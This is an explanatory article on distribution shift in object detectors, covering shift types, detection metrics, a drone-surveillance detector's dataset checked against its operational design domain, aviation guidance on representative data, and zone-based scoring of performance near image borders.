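# Distribution shift between training data and deployment conditions in object detectors

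## How training data and deployment conditions can differ for an object detector

An object detector is a model that finds objects of given kinds in an image and marks where each one is. People draw boxes around the objects in many thousands of pictures, and training adjusts the model until it draws similar boxes itself. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians and traffic lights, ecologists to find animals in pictures from automatic cameras, and security firms to find weapons in video. Developers usually measure a detector's accuracy on pictures set aside from the same collection that supplied the training pictures. The measured accuracy may not hold if the cameras, places or objects where the detector is used differ from those in the collection. Such a difference is called distribution shift.

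### What a detector puts out and how it learns

An object detector takes a single image, a grid of pixel values, as input. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors that have to work outside the setting of their training data, describes the output as a set of triples (b, c, s). The box b is defined by four numbers (for instance, two for the position of its centre, plus its width and height), c is a class such as "person", and s is a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The number of triples varies from image to image. For a street scene, the output might be a box around a pedestrian with the class "person" and a score of 0.91, and another around a litter bin, also with the class "person", at 0.32. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove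 the box around the litter bin, while 0.25 would keep it as a false alarm.

Each training picture comes with a list of correct boxes and classes. *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the training of Faster R-CNN, a well-known detector with three parts. The first turns the image into a map of visual features, the second proposes regions that may contain an object, and the third assigns a class to each region and corrects its box. The second and third parts each have two penalties, one for wrong class probabilities and one for wrong box coordinates, and training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over all the training pictures. This total doesn't account for where the detector will be used. If only one training object in a thousand is at the edge of the frame, such objects contribute roughly a thousandth of the total,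 so a model can handle them badly without raising it much.

### Scoring a detector

Evaluators decide whether a predicted box is correct by computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is 10 pixels too far right, the shared area is 9,000 pixels and the total area is 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82. The same error lowers the IoU more for a smaller object. With 20-by-20 boxes, the shared area is 200 pixels and the total area is 600, so the IoU is 0.33. Under the common requirement that IoU be at least 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct, while the second counts as both a missed object and a false detection.

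Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a set of pictures contains 10 drones and the detector returns 12 boxes, 8 of them correct, precision is 8/12 = 0.67 and recall is 8/10 = 0.80. Both depend on the confidence threshold, and lowering it never reduces recall but usually adds false alarms. Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on a single threshold. The survey *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) defines AP as the area under the precision-recall curve. Evaluators compute it for each class and then average over classes, and this average is often called mAP.

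For example, suppose there are four birds and the detector returns five boxes, which in order of decreasing confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.50, and 3/4 at a recall of 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth bird, so the last quarter of the curve adds nothing to the AP, which is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0 = 0.69.

Most published comparisons use COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Its main score averages AP over ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95. *YOLO26* (2026) lists the large detector RF-DETR-XXL at 59.9 on this averaged score, but at 78.2 when an IoU of 0.50 is enough. COCO also reports AP by object size, where "small" means an area under 32 × 32 pixels and "large" means one over 96 × 96. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) lists the compact detector YOLO11-S at 47.0 overall, 29.0 on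 small objects and 64.4 on large ones. A buyer whose cameras mostly capture distant, small objects should expect an AP nearer 29 than 47, before accounting for any other differences from COCO.

Even the ranking of two detectors may change from one dataset to another. According to *RF-DETR* (2025), D-FINE's developers used COCO's validation images to compare many training settings, then reported the best result on those same images. On the test images of another benchmark, RF100-VL, D-FINE did worse than RT-DETR, the older detector it builds on.

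### Kinds of shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct answer, the full list of boxes and classes. P_train(x, y) is the probability of meeting that image with that answer in the training data, and P_use(x, y) is the same probability in service. Distribution shift means that the two differ, P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y), and *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it in this general form. Either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

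P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, while the correct answer for any given image, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Other causes it lists include a camera that has started to blur, more fog than the designers allowed for, and scenes too dangerous or expensive to photograph in the right numbers. It also mentions a car built for American roads and imported to Britain, which is outside the car's operational design domain, the written specification of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For detection, Chen and colleagues distinguish changes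 in lighting, style and resolution, which affect the whole image, from changes in an object's appearance, size and viewpoint, which affect only the region around it.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. In the simplest case, the classes look the same but occur at different rates, as when one city has more pedestrians per car than another. *Predicting Class Distribution Shift for Reliable Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2023) considers a robot that moves to a new environment with a different mix of objects. A method that first estimated the new mix and then adapted the detector with unlabelled images gained 4.7 points of mAP in one scenario. In detection, label shift can also occur in the number of objects per image rather than in their classes. *Task-specific Inconsistency Alignment for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2022) finds this to be the main label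 difference between KITTI and Cityscapes, two street-image datasets that researchers often pair.

Concept shift changes P(y | x), so that the same picture now has a different correct answer. A town might count riders of electric scooters as pedestrians until a new rule gives them a class of their own. In detection the drawing of the boxes can change as well, and Deshmukh and colleagues list box tightness and the fineness of the class scheme among the ways in which datasets disagree. Suppose one team draws a person's box at 40 by 100 pixels and another team leaves a margin of 10 pixels on every side. The IoU between the two boxes is 4,000/7,200 = 0.56. A detector that had learned the first convention perfectly would fail on that person wherever the test required 0.75, with nothing wrong in its eyesight, so to speak. (Concept drift, a term from work on systems that run for months, is wider: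 it covers change over time in the incoming data or in how that data relates to the correct answer.)

Distinguishing these shifts is useful because their remedies differ. For many cases of covariate shift, *Shift Happens* suggests reweighting the training examples and retraining. For label shift, Bayes' theorem can be used to adjust the predicted probabilities once the new class rates are known. Concept shift is harder to correct because the relation between image and answer has changed in an unknown way, so someone has to find out what the new answers are.

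These kinds of shift overlap, however, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes. Suppose that each picture fully determines its label, so that P(y | x) is always 0 or 1, and that pedestrians become twice as common but look the same as before. This is label shift by definition, but it is also covariate shift, because pictures with pedestrians have become more frequent while the correct label for each picture is unchanged. The literature is also inconsistent about borderline cases. Hodge and colleagues classify a changed camera angle as a "semantic" shift, their term for label and concept shift, although by the formulas it would be covariate shift if the correct boxes for each picture stayed the same.

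### Layout, scale, density and background

Surveys of object detection therefore add a kind of shift defined by scene content. Deshmukh and colleagues call it contextual shift, which covers changes in scene layout, object scale, object density, occlusion and background. For example, the class "car" may be equally common in two datasets, and the cars equally recognisable to a person, but one dataset shows them in streets and the other in car parks.

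In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) altered COCO images one property at a time and ran five detectors on the results. In one series, they cut out a single object, resized, rotated or moved it, and filled the hole with generated background. Shrinking the object increased misses by 106% on average (41% to 168% across the five detectors), while enlarging it reduced them by about 9%. Moving the object within the image did much less harm than shrinking it, and AP kept about 94% of its value on average. These results suggest that size matters more than position, at least for COCO's varied photographs and for moves within the same scene. They do not cover detectors trained on objects that were nearly all in one part of the frame.

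In another series they replaced the background. To say how well an object and a scene go together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often object o and scene type p occur in the same picture with how often they would by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = [log P(o, p) − log (P(o) · P(p))] / [−log P(o, p)]

The value runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means chance. A pizza in a pizzeria scores 0.87, and a pizza in a Zen garden scores −0.18. Across all the new backgrounds, misses rose by between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN), while false alarms fell in all five models. These percentages depend heavily on how few objects a model missed originally. For example, a rise from 5 misses per hundred objects to 16 is an increase of 220%. AP fell much less. Faster R-CNN had the largest percentage rise in misses but kept about 89% of its AP.

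Pasted objects look slightly wrong, and this alone could cause detection errors. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this by varying the blending and then by using unaltered COCO images. They sorted about 36,000 objects in the unaltered images by how well each fitted its scene and divided them into fifths. AP was 23–35% lower in the least typical fifth than in the middle one. It was also 6–14% lower in the most typical fifth, which they tentatively attribute to detectors having learned overly narrow pairings of object and scene. Using unaltered images rules out pasting artifacts, but objects in odd places may again also be smaller or half hidden, and sorting by scene does not separate those causes.

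### Why detection differs from image classification

An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, while a detector has to decide at every position whether there is an object, and most positions hold only background. One photograph may contain a large car in the middle and six small pedestrians at the sides, so one object in an image can be typical of the training data while another is unusual. Checking whether a dataset covers what it should therefore requires counting objects as well as images.

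A detector's answer also includes the position and size of each object's box. A drone in the upper left corner needs a different box from the same drone in the centre, whereas a classifier would answer "drone" to both. If the positions or sizes of objects change, the distribution of correct answers changes too, even if no class becomes more or less common. Deshmukh and colleagues add that class and box can fail separately. A detector may still recognise a car in unfamiliar surroundings but place its box badly, because the part of the detector that corrects boxes learned from objects of other sizes.

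Errors in one stage of a detector also affect later stages. If a two-stage detector proposes no region around an object, improving the classifier alone cannot recover that object. Zlotnikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their background swaps. On the least compatible backgrounds, the proportion of objects with at least one reasonably placed candidate box, at any confidence, fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only part of the lost recall, because many of the missed objects have no low-scoring box.

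### How the mix of objects changes the score

A detector's overall score can fall when the mix of objects changes, even if it handles each kind of object as well as before. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, describes data as a mixture of groups, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. Each group has its own fixed distribution, but the proportions of the groups may differ between training and deployment. In one example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, so its average accuracy depends on how many images come from each region.

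Take an invented detector that finds 95% of the objects in the central part of the frame and 60% of those elsewhere. Its developers test it on photographs in which 70% of the objects are central. Recall is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845.

The customer mounts it on a fixed camera where objects enter from the sides and only 10% are central. Recall is now

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.635.

The model and its detection rate in each part of the frame are unchanged, but it misses 36.5% of objects in deployment, compared with 15.5% in the test.

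Overall recall is the number of objects found divided by the total number of objects, so it equals the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the objects times the recall within that group. If recall is equal in every group, changing the shares does not change overall recall, so a visible mismatch in the data may do no harm. Koh and colleagues found several datasets like this, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations, and left them out of their benchmark for that reason.

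The rule applies to recall at a fixed threshold. Precision also depends on false alarms, which come largely from the background. AP depends on how all the boxes rank against one another, so it can't be split into a sum over groups, and evaluators have to compute it separately for each group. Zone precision, for example, is AP computed separately for each zone of the image.

Recall is hard to estimate precisely for small groups. If the invented test set held 100 objects, only 30 lay outside the centre, and the figure of 0.60 rests on finding 18 of them. The usual 95% margin on that figure is about ±0.18. The test measured recall least precisely for this group, which makes up most of the objects in service, so recall in service could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.79.

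Recall within a group can also change, and then the rule gives the wrong overall recall even with the right shares. Suppose the customer's camera runs at night too, and darkness lowers recall to 0.80 in the centre and 0.40 elsewhere. Overall recall at night is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.44, whereas reweighting the daytime results predicts 0.635. If the test set contains no pictures from a group, the rule can't be used for that group until someone collects and labels some.

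## Checking a drone detector's training images against its operating conditions

A distribution shift takes the least effort to find before training, when developers can compare their images with a written description of the conditions in which the detector will work. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a system that watches sensitive sites for intruding drones. A radar scans a 120-degree sector out to 5 km and classifies objects as drones, birds or others. The radar performs poorly on small objects, so a camera with an object detector has to confirm what they are.

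The detector must find any object at least 0.5 m across within 800 m. Belcaid and colleagues divide this range into three areas by distance and require a classification accuracy of at least 90% in the two nearer areas and 80% in the farthest, A3. The false alarm rate must stay below 20%, and the detector must return a result within 50 milliseconds.

### From scenarios to an operational design domain

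Aviation engineers specified operating conditions long before aircraft carried trained models. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, adapt the practice to machine learning. They call the conditions in which a whole product must work its operational domain, and the part of it that engineers assign to one component an operational design domain (ODD). In their example, a component handles take-off at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of zero and above. Another part of the system must then detect take-offs from below sea level and keep those cases from reaching the model.

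An ODD gives a range for each parameter, such as wind, brightness or pitch angle, and, where relevant, how often each value occurs. Comparing distributions requires these frequencies, because a training set can cover a parameter's whole range and still have nearly all its images at one end.

Belcaid and colleagues began with operational scenarios from experts in the field. In one, the system is in a European town with buildings under 15 m high, at 2 pm on a clear winter day. A 50 × 50 × 20 cm drone appears on the left, 450 m away, and flies straight towards the system at 1 m/s, with the sun in view. From such scenarios they derived limits for the system's operational design domain (ODD): quadrotors and birotors of 0.5 to 1 m, urban, suburban or rural surroundings, hours from 6 am to 10 pm, and lighting from sunny to slightly cloudy.

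These limits partly conflict. In a European winter it is dark at both 6 am and 10 pm, and "sunny to slightly cloudy" does not describe darkness. Issue 02 of the concept paper on machine learning (2024) from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so the permitted hours could vary with the season.

The developers considered unusual conditions separately. They wanted the training and test data to include some, such as a drone painted green to hide against grass. They excluded others, such as aeroplanes and helicopters that look like drones from a distance, because the operator can avoid installing the system near an airport. This exclusion is justified only if every operator does so.

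Kaakai and colleagues define an edge case more narrowly, as data with exactly one parameter at the end of its range. The green drone isn't at the end of any range that Belcaid and colleagues list. Counting such images in the dataset would require adding a parameter, such as the contrast between drone and background. Kaakai and colleagues also warn about "novelty" data, which fall within every listed range but would fall outside the ODD if it included a parameter that its authors forgot. An image with a raindrop on the lens might be an example. Monitoring in operation may miss such data, since the system does not measure the parameter that would reveal them.

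### Stating the limits in image terms

A photograph doesn't show directly that a drone is 450 m away, so the developers had to restate the ODD as properties that they could measure in the images themselves. For size this is simple geometry. An object of width W at distance d has a width in the image of

w = f · W / d,

where f is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. If the drone comes twice as close, its image is twice as wide.

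In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a fuller version for a camera that finds the runway during landing. Their system-level ODD is a cone of aircraft positions between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the touchdown target and up to 4 degrees to either side, with limits on pitch, roll and yaw. Two matrices, one for the camera's position and orientation and one for its optics, convert each aircraft position into the runway's location in the image. Weather has no such formula, so Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into contrast and brightness, and say the developer has to justify the translation.

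Belcaid and colleagues give four examples of image-level limits for the drone detector, including a range of object sizes and a requirement that object positions be uniform along both axes of the image. Under this requirement, a drone is as likely to be in a corner as in a patch of the same size in the middle.

The third limit concerns spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across the picture. It is lower for clear sky than for grass. The dominant patterns must repeat at intervals (wavelengths) of more than 20 pixels. The fourth limit sets a range for mean brightness, which the developers compute by averaging V, the brightness component of the HSV colour code, over all pixels.

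### What the comparison found

Belcaid and colleagues then plotted the positions of the objects in their original dataset, which they had assembled from private and public sources. About 70% of the objects lay in a very narrow area at the centre of the image. Belcaid and colleagues do not explain why, but footage in which someone keeps the camera pointed at the drone would produce this pattern.

A dataset that mostly shows drones in the middle of the image would match operating conditions only if most intruders flew in from far away along the camera's axis. Real intruders often enter the picture from the side and may leave the same way. The developers feared that the network would learn to associate drones with the middle of the image and detect them less accurately near the edge.

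They also plotted the box sizes, found that almost 95% were smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, and judged this compliant with the ODD. Whether it complies depends on how the limits are read. The paper gives them as 20 px² to 400 px², with 95% of objects between 20 px² and 100 px². Taken literally, px² is a unit of area, and a box of 100 by 100 pixels has an area of 10,000 px², a hundred times the 100 px² limit. On that reading, the reported histogram does not show compliance. The histogram and the limits agree if the limits refer to the side of the box, so that boxes measure from 20 by 20 to 400 by 400 pixels and 95% are no larger than 100 by 100.

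Geometry supports the second reading, at least for a lens of fixed focal length. If a 0.5 m drone at 800 m is 20 pixels wide, the focal length is 32,000 pixels and a 1 m drone is 400 pixels wide at 80 m. The limits then cover most of the space that the system watches. If the limits were areas, the same small drone would be about 4.5 pixels wide, and a 1 m drone would exceed the maximum at distances below about 360 m. The ODD would then exclude many of the closest intruders, which the system has to detect fastest.

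### Turning the visual check into a test

Belcaid and colleagues judged both properties by looking at plots. With 70% of objects in the middle, nobody needs a statistical test to see the problem, but a less extreme case would be open to argument. A chi-square test compares the number of boxes observed in each part of the image, O, with the number expected, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For example, an invented set of 1,000 boxes might have 700 box centres in the middle cell of a 5 by 5 grid, with the other 300 spread evenly over the remaining 24 cells, an average of 12.5 each. If positions were uniform, each cell would contain about 40. The middle cell adds (700 − 40)²/40 = 10,890 to χ², and the others add 18.9 each, or about 454 together, for a total of about 11,344. With uniform positions, χ² would exceed 36.4 only 5% of the time, so the test strongly rejects uniformity.

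In a very large dataset, the same test will reject an even distribution because of differences too small to matter. With a million boxes, a middle cell holding 4.2% of them instead of 4% gives a χ² of about 104. Reporting the size of the difference also helps, for instance as the share of boxes that would have to change cells to make the grid even. That share is 66% in the first example and 0.2% in the second.

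The threshold of 36.4 also assumes that the boxes are independent observations, but boxes from frames of the same video are not. In the scenario above, a drone flies straight at the system at 1 m/s from 450 m away. If the camera is fixed and records 25 frames per second, the drone stays at the same point in the picture and appears about 0.2% wider after one second, so the 25 boxes from that second are nearly the same observation.

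Suppose that the 1,000 boxes come from 50 videos with 20 almost identical frames each. Repeating every observation 20 times multiplies χ² by 20. For perfectly uniform intrusions, the average χ² would then be 480 instead of 24, and the test would nearly always report a bias that doesn't exist. The correction is to divide by 20, or to use one frame per video. In the example with 700 central boxes, this still leaves a χ² of about 567, far above the threshold. (Fifty observations on 25 cells are too few for the threshold to be exact, so a coarser grid would be better.)

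For object size, a distance between two distributions is often more useful than a grid. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which give the share of objects at or below each size. The Wasserstein distance is the total area between the curves, which equals the average number of pixels by which sizes in one set would have to change to match the other.

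Suppose drones in service are 20, 40, 60 and 80 pixels wide in equal numbers, while half the drones in the training images are 20 pixels wide and half are 40. All the training drones are at most 40 pixels wide, compared with half of those in service, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is 20 pixels. If the largest drones in service were 400 pixels wide instead of 80, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would still be 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 100 pixels. The Wasserstein distance is therefore the better warning when a detector has to handle objects much larger or smaller than those in its training images.

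### Matching histograms, missing combinations

Each of these tests examines one property at a time. Suppose that half the drones the detector encounters in service appear small and half large, half are in front of sky and half in front of buildings, and the training set has the same proportions. The size and background histograms then match exactly. But if every small drone in the training set is in front of sky and every large one is in front of a building, the set contains no small drones in front of buildings, and the detector may well miss a distant drone over a town.

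Cappi and colleagues take their definition of representativeness from the emerging aviation guidance. It requires that a dataset cover the full range of each parameter and that "the distribution of each parameter matches the specified distribution." A dataset could meet both requirements and still lack whole combinations of parameters.

EASA's concept paper suggests finding such gaps by dividing the ODD into multidimensional cells and counting the data points in each. The number of cells grows quickly. With 25 positions, 5 size ranges, 3 types of surroundings and 2 lighting conditions, there are 750 cells, so 1,000 boxes average 1.3 per cell. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations matter, probably with help from the people who wrote the scenarios.

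Even a full grid covers only the properties that somebody thought to measure. For quantities such as altitude or image brightness, EASA lists the chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests as possible checks. But it warns that such quantities may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can list every possible background. As an alternative, it describes a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended distribution. The function must give high probabilities for data from that distribution and low probabilities for other data, and checking it requires no labelled boxes.

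### Moving the drones, and adding new backgrounds

Collecting new footage would have been the most direct remedy for the central bias. Belcaid and colleagues considered it too expensive to rely on alone, since they would have needed many drones programmed to make many kinds of intrusion, and each flight would have yielded a series of dependent images. They altered the existing images instead. Their main procedure works as follows:

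1. Take an original image, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, in which the position of the drone is known.
2. Surround it with background images to form a larger picture.
3. Work out the drone's position in the larger picture.
4. Choose at random a window of 640 by 640 pixels that contains the drone, cut it out and save it with the new position.

The description of the second step is inconsistent. The algorithm specifies 7 background images, although a three-by-three arrangement needs 8 around the original, and the worked example uses 9 copies of the same picture. Either way, the procedure never resizes the drone, so it changes the positions but not the distribution of sizes. After the correction, the plotted positions were uniform along both axes.

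In one example, the drone is 486 pixels from the top and 921 from the left of the original image, close to the centre. In the new image it is 486 pixels from the top and 510 from the left, towards the lower right corner. The window used for the new image fits entirely inside the original. About 69% of randomly placed windows around this drone would fit, because the original is wide enough for any sideways shift but, at 1,080 pixels high, too short for some vertical ones. The other 31% would include a strip of added background, with a visible join unless someone blends the edges.

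For this drone, a window contains a join if and only if the drone is within 46 pixels of the window's top border or 154 pixels of its bottom border. A network could therefore learn to associate joins with drones near the border, but the joins will not be there in service. The procedure can also cut windows from pictures without a drone, and joins in those windows would weaken the association. Belcaid and colleagues do not discuss joins or blending.

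The developers used two other techniques that create artificial edges. Inlaying places a drone in front of a different background, such as sky or a town. Mosaic combines four samples of 320 by 320 pixels into one image of 640 by 640, with slight changes in brightness and geometry. This puts several backgrounds into one training image, and the rotated and mirrored samples show drones at more angles. They also varied the number of drones per image from 0 to 4.

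The final dataset was more than three times the size of the original but did not contain three times as much information, because different windows cut around the same drone show it in the same light and at the same angle. Cappi and colleagues had a similar problem with their synthetic runway images. A model may overfit to thousands of similar images of one runway, but a few dozen images per runway leave out many unusual conditions.

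Augmented copies of an image can inflate the test score if they appear in both the training and test sets. Belcaid and colleagues split the data into training, validation and test sets after augmentation, and they do not describe any rule that keeps all versions of an original image in the same set. Without one, the test set could include a drone from a training image, moved by a few hundred pixels. In its concept paper, EASA asks for a test set that shares no data points with the other two, ideally collected from real data.

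### Overlapping tiles

The trained model, a version of the fast detector YOLOv3-tiny, takes images of 640 by 640 pixels, while the camera produces images of 1,920 by 1,080. Shrinking the whole image to fit would reduce a 20-pixel drone to less than 7 pixels, so for the farthest area, A3, Belcaid and colleagues cut the image into eight tiles of the model's input size and run the model on each.

Tiles without overlap would cut some drones in half. The developers also cite earlier work in which detectors performed badly on complete objects near a border, an effect that researchers partly attribute to the way networks pad the edges of an image. They therefore let neighbouring tiles overlap by about 30%, so that a drone close to the border of one tile is farther inside another. If the overlap is o pixels wide and the drone w pixels wide, the worst position is the middle of the overlap. The drone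 is then

m = (o − w) / 2

pixels from the border of either tile. Eight evenly spaced tiles, in four columns and two rows, overlap by about 213 pixels horizontally and 200 vertically. A 20-pixel drone is then at least 90 pixels from every internal border in at least one tile, and a 100-pixel drone at least 50.

Overlapping tiles can't help at the outer edge of the camera picture, because there is no neighbouring tile there. A drone entering from the side first appears at this edge, and detecting it then depends on how well the model has learned to handle borders. Tiling and relocation therefore solve partly different problems.

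In the two nearer areas the drones look larger, and the system uses three tiles of 1,080 by 1,080 pixels, which it shrinks to the model's input size. Using fewer tiles also saves time. In the fastest version that Belcaid and colleagues report, the model takes 15 ms per tile, so three tiles take 45 ms. Eight tiles would take 120 ms if processed one after another, and processing them in batches brought no gain. They say both arrangements meet the latency requirement, but they don't give a total time for eight tiles to compare with the 50 ms limit.

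### Are central drones really a bias?

The correction may have made the dataset less realistic. The radar normally turns the camera towards the drone, so most drones in service might appear near the centre of the image. Belcaid and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose to ignore the radar because they did not consider its pointing reliable. A detector trained mostly on centred drones could miss an intruder when the radar was wrong.

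This caution seems reasonable because the camera's horizontal field of view is only about 3.4 degrees, under the drone-size assumptions above. A radar error of 1 degree would move the drone roughly 560 pixels from the centre of the image, more than halfway to the edge. The paper does not give the radar's angular accuracy, so the real spread of positions is unknown. The radar can also track several objects at once, but the camera can point at only one.

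The tiles weaken the objection further. With the eight-tile arrangement, a drone at the exact centre of the camera picture appears in four tiles, and in each of them its centre is only about 100 pixels from two borders. So in A3, even a perfect radar would not put the drone at the centre of the images that the model receives, as it is in the original dataset. It would in the nearer areas, where the middle of three evenly spaced tiles has the same centre as the camera picture.

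The uniform distribution of drone positions is still an assumption about operating conditions, and it would be wrong for other cameras. Cappi and colleagues found the runways in their training and test images mainly around the centre, with large empty areas at the top and bottom. These areas were empty partly because of a watermark, which they planned to crop out, and partly because the permitted range of pitch keeps the runway out of them. Adding runways there would therefore train the model on views that its ODD excludes. They also found that runways in real footage were slightly towards the lower right, apparently because of the cameras' positions in the cockpits. For the drone system, recordings from the installed camera could eventually replace the assumption of uniform positions with a measured distribution.

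A more serious gap in the evidence is that Belcaid and colleagues do not report detection scores from before and after the correction. Their plots show that the corrected dataset meets the position requirement, but not whether the detector finds more drones at the edge or loses accuracy in the centre. The gain may not be large, since changing objects' positions did little harm to the COCO detectors of Zlotnikov and colleagues, although the drone dataset was far more centred than COCO. Testing this would require training the same model on the original and corrected datasets for the same number of steps, then comparing recall at the centre and at the edge on real, unaltered footage. Separate runs with relocation, inlays and mosaics would show which of them helped.

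### Aviation rules on representative data

The drone detection system is ground-based, but its developers chose to follow aviation guidance because they wanted high reliability. Under EASA's concept paper, a developer must define the operational design domain of the machine-learning component, set requirements for the data and verify that the data meet them. Those requirements must cover completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. The paper allows augmentation and synthetic data to fill gaps. It defines representative data as data sampled independently from the right distribution, so a thousand frames from a few videos would not be representative even if their histogram matched that distribution perfectly.

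The guidance leaves much of the method to the developer. The concept paper states that completeness has to be assessed case by case, which usually requires extensive expert work. A two-year research project for EASA, summarised in the *MLEAP Final Report*, produced a grid for selecting methods to check completeness and representativeness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still finds only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about a whole system into an ODD for its trained component. Belcaid and colleagues had to make that translation themselves, and the confusion over px² arose in one of its results.

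By the autumn of 2026 these documents were still not binding rules. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. The agency has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which extends to advanced automation, and invited comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

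The industry standard that Belcaid and colleagues followed, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International are writing it together, and Kaakai co-chairs the EUROCAE group. Kaakai and colleagues noted in 2023 that aviation standards had no process for verifying that data cover the ODD of a machine-learning component, and they planned to develop one.

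Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version of the standard in the second quarter of 2025. EUROCAE (2025) opened a draft for consultation that August, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The word "Certified" in the drone paper's title is therefore an overstatement, because Belcaid and colleagues followed parts of an unfinished standard and report no approval by any authority.

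## Measuring how detection worsens towards the image border

Belcaid and colleagues expected a detector trained on drones near the centre of the image to do worse near the edge, but they did not measure this. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure it by dividing the image into zones and scoring a detector in each. Every detector they tested on COCO scored lowest in the zone along the border. The measurement is fairly solid, but their explanation for the lower scores has weaker support.

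### Photographer's bias

People tend to place the object of interest near the middle of a photograph, which researchers call photographer's bias. Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, attribute it to a preference for centred compositions and to the human eye, which sees sharply only in a small central region. Datasets built from such photographs share this bias. Wloka and Tsotsos (2020), in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, overlaid the outlines of all the labelled objects in COCO's validation images and found that objects were densest just below the centre and rare along the border, especially in the upper corners.

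Geometry also keeps box centres away from the image border. A box has to fit inside the image, so its centre is at least half its width from either side. If an object's box spans 60% of the image's width, its centre must lie in the middle 40%, regardless of the photographer's intent.

The bias persists in datasets that researchers still use. *HiddenObjects* (Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues, 2026) found that box centres cluster strongly in the middle of the image in COCO, in PASCAL VOC (an older benchmark with 20 classes), in the detection part of ImageNet and in PIPE, a newer dataset made by erasing objects from photographs. The centres are spread more evenly in ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes.

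Schouten and colleagues' own dataset also spread objects more evenly across the image than the object-centred datasets did. They had an image generator try to add objects at about 1,000 places in each of 27,000 scenes, then used a detector to check which attempts had worked. Benches still clustered at the bottom centre, although a bench could stand anywhere on the ground. They attribute such patterns to the web photographs that the generator learned from, so synthetic images can carry the same bias.

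### Five zones and a score for each

Zheng and colleagues define a series of nested rectangles, all centred on the middle of an image of width W and height H. Rectangle R_i has its top left corner at (r_i · W, r_i · H) and its bottom right corner at ((1 − r_i) · W, (1 − r_i) · H), where

r_i = i / (2n), for i = 0, 1, …, n.

They use n = 5, so r_i rises from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. R_0 is the whole image and R_5 is a single point. Each zone is the part of R_i that lies outside R_(i+1), and its share of the image area is

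(1 − i/5)² − (1 − (i + 1)/5)².

The five shares, from the border inwards, are 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. The outer ring of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel picture is 192 pixels wide at the sides and 108 pixels high at the top and bottom.

For zone precision (ZP), only the true boxes and detections whose centres lie in a zone count towards its score. To express the unevenness in one number, Zheng and colleagues take the variance of the five scores,

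Var = (1/5) · Σ (ZP_k − mean ZP)²,

which is 0 for a detector that scores the same everywhere. The variance counts the central rectangle as heavily as the outer ring, which has nine times the area. An earlier paper by the same group, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection*, instead weights each score by the area of its zone. For the detector GFocal on COCO this gives 35.7, compared with an AP of 40.1. The weighted score only approximates the AP that evenly spread objects would produce.

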